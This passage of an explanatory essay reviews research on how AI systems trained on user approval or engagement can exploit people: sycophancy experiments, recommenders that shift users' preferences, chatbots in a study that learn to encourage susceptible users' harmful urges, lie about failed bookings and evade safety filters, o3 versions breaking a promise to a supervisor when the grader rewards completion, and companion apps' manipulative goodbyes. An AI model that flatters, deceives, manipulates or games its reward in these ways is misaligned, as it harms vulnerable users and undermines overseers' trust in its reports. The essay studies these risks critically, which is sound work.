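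*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports a similar benefit in simulated groups, though, as the title suggests, only when the bias is moderate.

The benefit also depends on the better option staying better. If the two apps swapped quality and the commuter stayed with hers, her values for them would drift to about 0.57 and 0.43, so she would still prefer the app that was now worse. She would have to try the other app often enough for its good stories to count as confirmation before her preference changed. A company that impresses its users early and then lets quality slip would benefit from this delay, especially if its users rarely try a competitor.

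### Better than what?

People also seem to learn an option's value relative to its context, as Palminteri and Maël Lebreton have argued. An option can therefore look good because a person encountered it among worse ones.

Suppose a shopper sees two products worth 0.1 and 0.3 on one page, and two worth 0.6 and 0.9 on another. If she remembers only how each compares with its page's average, the 0.3 product scores +0.1 and the 0.6 product scores −0.15. When she later chooses between those two, she picks the 0.3 product, even though it is worth half as much. Real people probably keep some memory of the absolute values, which would weaken the effect.

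A store or recommender that controls which products appear together could use this without changing any of them, by introducing the item it wants to sell alongside poor ones. This differs from the hot stove effect because the shopper has seen all four products and still misjudges them.

### When the feedback is an opinion

A chatbot's reply can also act as feedback on a choice. Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister and asks others whether she was right. Let V be how right she thinks she was, and count each opinion as 1 if it supports her and 0 if it doesn't. If opinions are evenly split, equal learning rates would leave V around 0.5, while a rate of 0.4 for supportive opinions and 0.1 for the others would leave it around 0.8.

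Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If a sycophantic chatbot always takes her side, V will approach 1 with either pair of learning rates, so constant agreement can mislead even a learner whose two rates are equal. Unequal rates matter more when someone later disagrees. If three friends in a row tell her that she was wrong, V falls from 1 to 0.42 with a single rate of 0.25, but only to 0.73 with an α_dis of 0.1.

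Confirmation bias could also help a false prediction persist despite contrary experience. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* explains that a misleading cue about how painful or difficult something will be should lose its influence as people experience the actual pain or difficulty. If they learn less from experiences that contradict the cue than from those that confirm it, its influence can last or even grow.

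### People and biased AI

The experiments on AI feedback measure changes in people's judgments and intentions, but not separate learning rates for confirmation and correction, so they can't show that the asymmetry causes the changes.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.

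The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a network can't predict which sets people will call sad, it does best by always giving the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" for every set. When they used correct labels with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

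Next, 50 new people judged the faces, saw the biased network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the first answers they gave on each trial became more biased, going from about 50% "sad" before they began seeing the network's answers to 61% in the last block of trials. A comparison group saw other people's answers and showed no reliable change.

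The network influenced people partly because they gave its answers extra weight when they knew the answers came from an AI. People ended at 55% when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and at about 55% when they presented other people's answers as an AI's. The network's answers were also more biased and more consistent than people's.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. Working with a program that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up where people worked only with this program, their average overestimate reached 5.0 points. People absorbed a small part of the program's bias. They also underestimated how much it influenced them relative to an accurate program that improved their judgments.

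Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After viewing these pictures, people picked a white man as the probable financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The rate did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

These experiments show that bias can pass from people to an AI and then to other people, growing at each step. They did not include retraining the AI on data from the people it had influenced, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing. They also did not test how long the changes last.

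Confirmation bias also explains these results poorly, because people moved toward an AI that often disagreed with them. A person with equal learning rates would do the same if they believed the AI was good at the task, and Glickman and Sharot say such learning could be perfectly rational.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice is more closely related to the problem of confirmation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 26, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on such advice with 2,405 people in the United States.

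In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. They took the place of the person the forum had decided against and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to agree or to disagree, and the agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

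Afterwards, people rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference between those who received agreement and those who received criticism:

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
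| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about those. In the live chats, belief in being right was 25% higher and willingness to repair was 10% lower after agreement than after criticism. In an exploratory analysis of people's messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologized or admitted fault after agreement, compared with 75% after criticism.

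People also preferred the replies that agreed with them, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the imagined disputes with varied tone and the live chats, they also trusted the agreeing AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Training on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to reward agreement. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do after one exchange, and didn't check whether they used the AI again or made up with the other person.

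People rated replies labeled as human more highly than those labeled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to how far agreement changed their judgments. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to those judgments either. A warning label or a less friendly tone is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this effect.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of each difference came from agreement making people more confident and how much from criticism making them less so. Some people in the real conflicts may also have been right, and for them more confidence and less willingness to apologize would not necessarily be harmful. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if the forum's verdicts were fair.

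Cheng and colleagues suggest one explanation that doesn't depend on people learning more from confirmation than from correction. In an exploratory analysis, they found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. People may have become less willing to apologize simply because nothing reminded them of the other side.

A person who talks to a chatbot for months has many more chances to learn from its agreement. Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots' tendencies and users' biases can reinforce each other over long periods and strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable people, but this is a theory, not an experimental result. To test the role of unequal learning rates, researchers could mix agreement with equally strong criticism over many conversations and measure how much each reply changes people's views.

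## How training on user responses finds these weaknesses

Training on ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter users, because people prefer replies that take their side. Training can likewise exploit any other weakness that affects how people respond, even if nobody at the company intends it. This is because training adjusts the system to raise a score, and when the score comes from a person whom the system's outputs can change, one way to raise it is to change that person.

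*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that a company scores on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by learning more about its users. It can also score better if its choices make the users more predictable, perhaps by driving away people with unusual tastes. The score doesn't show which of these led to the better predictions.

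Such changes are not always bad. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake is working as intended, and a music service might teach a listener to enjoy jazz. But the score does not distinguish these cases from exploitation.

### Pleasing someone now or later

Suppose the commuter's news app sends her one story each morning. Story A is one she likes. Story B is an alarming report that pleases her less today but leaves her anxious for news, so whatever the app sends tomorrow will please her more. The scores below come from a test that Krueger and colleagues designed, with 1 added to each to avoid negative numbers:

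| Sent yesterday | Score for sending A today | Score for sending B today |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 |

Sending B instead of A lowers today's score by 0.5 and raises tomorrow's by 1. A one-step learner counts only today's score, which is 0.5 higher with A whatever the app sent yesterday. It therefore settles on A and scores 0.5 a day, although sending B every day would score 1.

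A long-horizon learner also counts tomorrow's score, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For this learner, sending B instead of A changes the total by −0.5 + γ, so it chooses B whenever γ is above 0.5. If the app had only two mornings left and had sent A the day before, it would do best by sending B and then A, for a total of 1.5, compared with 1 for sending A twice.

Krueger and colleagues found that training only on immediate responses can fail to prevent the problem if the company also selects between versions of the system. They used population-based training, which trains many versions in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings.

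In the news example, a version that sends B on a share p of mornings earns 0.5 + 0.5p a day on average, so sending B on 10% of mornings earns 0.55 and sending it on 90% earns 0.95. Daily training pushes both versions toward A, but selection copies the 90% version because its users have become easier to please. In the experiments, one-step learners almost never settled on the equivalent of B without selection but often did with it, especially when there were many versions and frequent replacements. A company that tests two versions of an app for a month and keeps the one with more visits is selecting in a similar way.

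Some one-step learners chose B even without selection. In three of five Q-learning runs, the learner took the equivalent of B about 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its rewards were for A after A (0.5) or B after B (1). It therefore credited the current choice of B with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the versions between copies of the environment, as a company might rotate them between groups of users. If one version makes its users easier to please, a competing version then benefits. This mostly worked in their simple tests, but not in their simulation of a news recommender.

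### Recommenders that change simulated users

In that simulation, users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and they visited more often if the top article interested them. Selecting between versions made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Only versions that predicted more than 60% of clicks caused more change than equally accurate versions trained without selection. A weak system may therefore show no sign of a problem that appears once it improves.

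Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders directly. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the feed could easily satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them easier to serve. The last column below scores the same recommendations by the preferences that users had at the start:

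| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users with their original preferences would have got nothing from its choices. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less.

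The penalized version also had to score well by users' original preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. It got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon recommender without the penalty. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement may disagree. The penalty can also prevent changes that people would welcome, such as a new interest.

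*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a recommender that chose 30 articles in a row for each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, an assumption loosely based on research into social media.

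The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although these earned few clicks. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. The opposing-side articles played the role of story B. Centrist users did not become polarized in this simulation, and the recommender gave them centrist articles.

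The polarizing strategy got about as many clicks as a simple rule that recommended ten articles at random, then stuck with the most successful source. But the recommender learned the polarizing strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. If real feeds were similar, a company that noticed the strategy could rule it out without losing many clicks.

All three simulations include the weakness by design. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The results show that ordinary training methods can find a way to change users when one exists, but they don't measure how often one exists with real people.

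### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment on chatbots, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to win the approval of simulated users.

In each round, the chatbot held hundreds or thousands of short conversations. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

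| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the harms |
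| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the method relied only on random variation to find better-rated replies and the chatbot's safety training discouraged harmful ones. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is plausible for the failed bookings, because no user could see the error, but many people with a gambling problem would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others, whose profiles described them as independent, did not.

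Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% did not prevent this because the chatbot could tell the groups apart. If it gives a reply only to users with a certain kind of profile, only those users rate it, so their small number slows the learning but doesn't reverse it.

The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a version where half the users were susceptible and the two groups' profiles differed only in favorite color, it learned to encourage harmful urges in users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful at first.

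In another version, the two groups began their conversations identically, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the other users. A system that can't identify susceptible people precisely may also harm some people who never rewarded the behavior.

### Attempts to stop it

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests, so the safety training could have given its developers false confidence.

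Those tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, often showed no change even in chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training. Tests that don't include susceptible users can't detect behavior that the chatbot shows only to them.

The researchers also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognize, and probably for a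 user too.

In the therapy and political settings, filtering failed in a different way. The filter recognized and removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from borderline replies that passed and went on to produce replies the filter would have rejected. A filter can therefore classify most conversations correctly and still let harmful behavior develop.

### Why simulated users weaken the result

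A language model playing a user who wants permission to gamble will almost always reward permission. Real people are less consistent. Some would feel ashamed afterwards or tell a friend, and most would never rate the response. The simulated users also faced no consequences after the conversation, so their feedback never reflected later gambling losses.

Some settings were also unusually favorable to manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action in the advice setting always had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. The experiment supports this argument if those users reward such replies consistently enough for a model to learn the pattern, and if their messages or history identify them.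 It can't show that real users meet either condition.

Most importantly, the simulated users did not learn. The chatbot discovered and satisfied their fixed tastes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training which users reward harmful replies, but it provides little evidence about reward schedules, habits or any other weakness that takes time to exploit. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but this was unstable and caused no more harm than training over one or two steps.

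Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on real evaluators' judgments led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct. This result makes it less likely that the problem is limited to simulated users, but the evaluators were judging answers to questions, not seeking help with an addiction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

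The company had trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings could favor agreeable answers, which probably made the model more sycophantic. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. So the preference for pleasing answers could affect both the model's training, through the ratings, and the release decision,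 through users' reactions.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This episode shows that a large company can make a chatbot more sycophantic without intending to, and that users' approval can help the change pass review. We can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently, or whether users changed their behavior in the few days the update was available.

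### Trial and error, or knowledge of people?

Training can find a weakness without any understanding of why it works. The trained adversary that steered people between two squares used no theory of psychology. The chatbot that targeted people who liked red relied only on a correlation between the color and good ratings; their susceptibility could not have been predicted from psychology. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many of them by earning rewards in unintended ways.

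Trial and error also finds tricks that earn reward without exploiting anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say "bye!" more often, sometimes in reply to gibberish, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This trick relied on when people press a button rather than on a weakness in how they learn. If such shortcuts are easier to find, training may settle on them first.

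A language model's training text probably includes research on near misses, irregular rewards and confirmation, so the model might also try tactics that random variation would take a very long time to produce. This matters most for tactics that need many coordinated steps. Random variation can easily produce a single flattering reply, but not a schedule that rewards someone generously for a month and then less often. A capable model might start from an idea about what people enjoy, as the two students who designed RaCaS did.

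A model may know a tactic without using it. A tendency to work out what earns reward and act on it could lead the model to use the tactic. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), they tested whether the behavior of four versions of OpenAI's o3 depended on what each version believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The versions were saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

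To change those beliefs, they trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one test, some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while others described the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
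|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, where later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders.

These results do not show that o3 exploits users. The experiments involved no human users, and the grader was a program, not a person whose habits or beliefs the model could change. Most of the tasks were short coding problems, and all the o3 versions came from a single training run. If users' ratings served as the grader, a model with this tendency might use what it knows about people to earn better ratings at their expense, but this is a conjecture that the experiments did not test.

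The chatbot in the therapy setting was actually slower to mistreat users it knew to be gullible. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. These justifications don't reveal the chatbot's motives, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer. But a developer who looks only for openly hostile reasoning would miss most of these cases.

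### Reasons to expect less of this in practice

Feedback is much scarcer in practice than in the simulations. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the share of thumbs-up from 50% to 52%. Distinguishing that difference from chance takes about 5,000 ratings of each kind of reply. If users rate 1% of replies, the company needs 500,000 replies of each kind, or 25 million if the tactic works on only 2% of users and the company can't tell in advance who they are. A small app might never collect enough relevant conversations, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could. Even then, a consistent preference for flattery would remain in the ratings, because more data only removes random noise.

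Developers also know that these signals are unreliable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a deployed chatbot, reports that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common, and seldom rewarded a useful clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on predicted user reactions and used them only to help choose among candidate replies. This probably reduces the pressure toward manipulation, but it still favors replies that please people.

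Short training horizons protect against some weaknesses more than others. Training a system on ratings of single replies does little to encourage it to shape users' habits over weeks, but strongly encourages flattery. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should penalize advice that people come to regret, but it also resembles the change from a one-step to a long-horizon learner that made story B worth sending. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if the company can tell whether users are more satisfied because the system served them better or because it made them easier to satisfy.

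Developers can look for the difference by measuring more than one response. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behavior over different periods, so that developers can see which behaviors a model is increasing and discourage the unwanted ones, though someone must still decide which ones are unwanted.

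Companies also have commercial reasons to intervene, since people who feel manipulated may leave. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, even though early users had liked it. But that update changed the chatbot for everyone, and the change was obvious. A tactic that affected 2% of users would be harder to notice, because the other 98% would have nothing to report and the people harmed might be giving the chatbot good ratings.

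## Evidence from feeds, chatbots and companion apps in use

The sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only a few days. Many feeds, chatbots and companion apps have run for years under commercial pressure to hold people's attention, so they should be better places to look for exploited weaknesses. But they are harder to study than a game with two squares, because outside researchers seldom know what a company trained its system to do and can rarely change it.

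### What people engage with and what they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicking, replying and lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives people what they want. In February 2023, 806 users of Twitter (now X) installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

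Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased time spent on the site compared with a chronological feed. The algorithm therefore improved the company's measure, time on the site, even though users valued its political tweets less.

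The weakness that fits best is the cue-driven response, since an angry post may catch people's attention before they decide whether they want to read it. But Milli and colleagues took a single snapshot of each feed, so they can't show that the feed taught anyone anything. People may also have given answers that sounded respectable rather than honest ones.

Ranking by stated preferences had its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said she wanted, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other political side. The top ten contained less hostility toward the user's own side but about as much toward her opponents. A feed trained on stated preferences could therefore flatter users politically, much as a chatbot trained on ratings does.

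### When arguing back trains the feed

A reply counts as engagement even if the user writes it to object. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with those the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

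Replies may help explain this. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies barely did, and Democrats' replies slightly contradicted their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would carry about two thirds of the total if every other action counted as much as a like. A user who replies to a post she hates might then see more posts like it, and reply to those too.

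This would be a failure of planning, because she can't see how her replies affect the feed. People in the study believed the feed fitted their values better than it did. But the loop itself is a conjecture, because Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replying changed anyone's feed. They had 961 labeled actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies.

### How engagement can rise while users lose

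Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a simple model to show that a company could make its users worse off even if it only wanted to please them. The model divides a viewer into two selves. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next video whenever the last one appealed to it. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as what the viewer really wants.

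The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The average visit then works out as follows:

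Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | Videos per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
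| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 | 4 |
| Still more moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 8 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.875, p = 0) | 8 | 8 |

Two of these changes raise viewing from five videos to eight. One leaves her better off and the other worse off, but a company that only counts videos can't tell which is which. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her viewing rises to ten videos per visit, at which point the visit is worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she quits altogether, so the company sees no decline before her viewing collapses.

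Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more valuable. If v rose steadily from 2 to 3 as p rose from 0 to 1, she would be best off when p was about 0.55 and she watched about six videos. Her viewing would peak between 14 and 15 videos, when the visit would again be worth nothing to her.

The viewer's weakness in this model is an imbalance between planning and automatic action. The model involves no learning, since her impulses don't grow stronger with use. This is partly why Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction. The model also assumes that she can foresee how a visit will turn out, so she stays away from the extremely moreish content. If she opened the app out of habit, she would watch 14 videos per visit and lose 4 units of value each time.

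The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use also suggests that engagement can differ from what users want. But in Milli and colleagues' data, the two conflicted only for political tweets, so how well engagement reflects what users want may depend on the type of content.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the end, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

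The differences between groups were small, and several went against expectations. People who used the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. The reported coefficients appear to be in scale points, which would make the differences 0.03 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale. Neither voice had a statistically significant overall effect on how much people socialized. The engaging voice did not consistently lead to more emotional conversations. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than free conversation did.

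These comparisons adjust for how long each person used the chatbot, which makes them less reliable than the random assignment suggests. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice probably affected how long they talked. If so, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time means comparing different kinds of people. Someone who uses a text chatbot for ten minutes a day may be more attached to it than someone who talks to a voice chatbot for the same time.

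Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely by the end but also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent the most time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. This is the result most relevant to compulsion, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy use. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Most people showed little dependence, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

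The trial didn't test an optimizing system, because the researchers created the engaging voice by giving the model instructions. It also didn't vary rewards, cues or the other features that the laboratory experiments manipulated. A chatbot trained to maximize minutes of use might well develop a similar voice. On this evidence, that voice alone would not obviously harm the average user.

But averages can hide a small group of users who differ from the rest. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotion in more than three million conversations, and found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users, including 1,743 who had been among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on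 at least one day. These heavy users were slightly more likely than randomly chosen voice users to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

These surveys therefore give little evidence that heavy users are usually dependent. They may also have missed the most dependent users, because the surveys were optional pop-ups on ChatGPT's website, and the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

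### What companion apps answer to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, people said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye is a clear signal to the software that it is about to lose the user's attention.

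The researchers tested six popular apps, sending each one 200 goodbyes after a short chat. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chat, but the replies came from the real apps. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply tried to manipulate the user into staying:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.ai | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
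| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The rate is 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were making the user feel guilty, pressing them for an answer, hinting at something they would miss, and describing physically holding them back.

The contrast with Flourish suggests that a company's aims matter, although Flourish is only one app. The test can't show why the other apps produced these replies. Training on engagement could have favored them, an employee could have asked for them in the model's instructions, or the model could have imitated dramatic farewells in fiction. Character.ai's users also create many of its characters.

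To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes:

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
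| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The hint about "one more thing" worked best, and people's ratings of their own feelings suggest it did so by making them curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

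A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the role of curiosity. The hint raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but made no reliable difference to how much they expected to enjoy continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the companion didn't need to build a relationship first.

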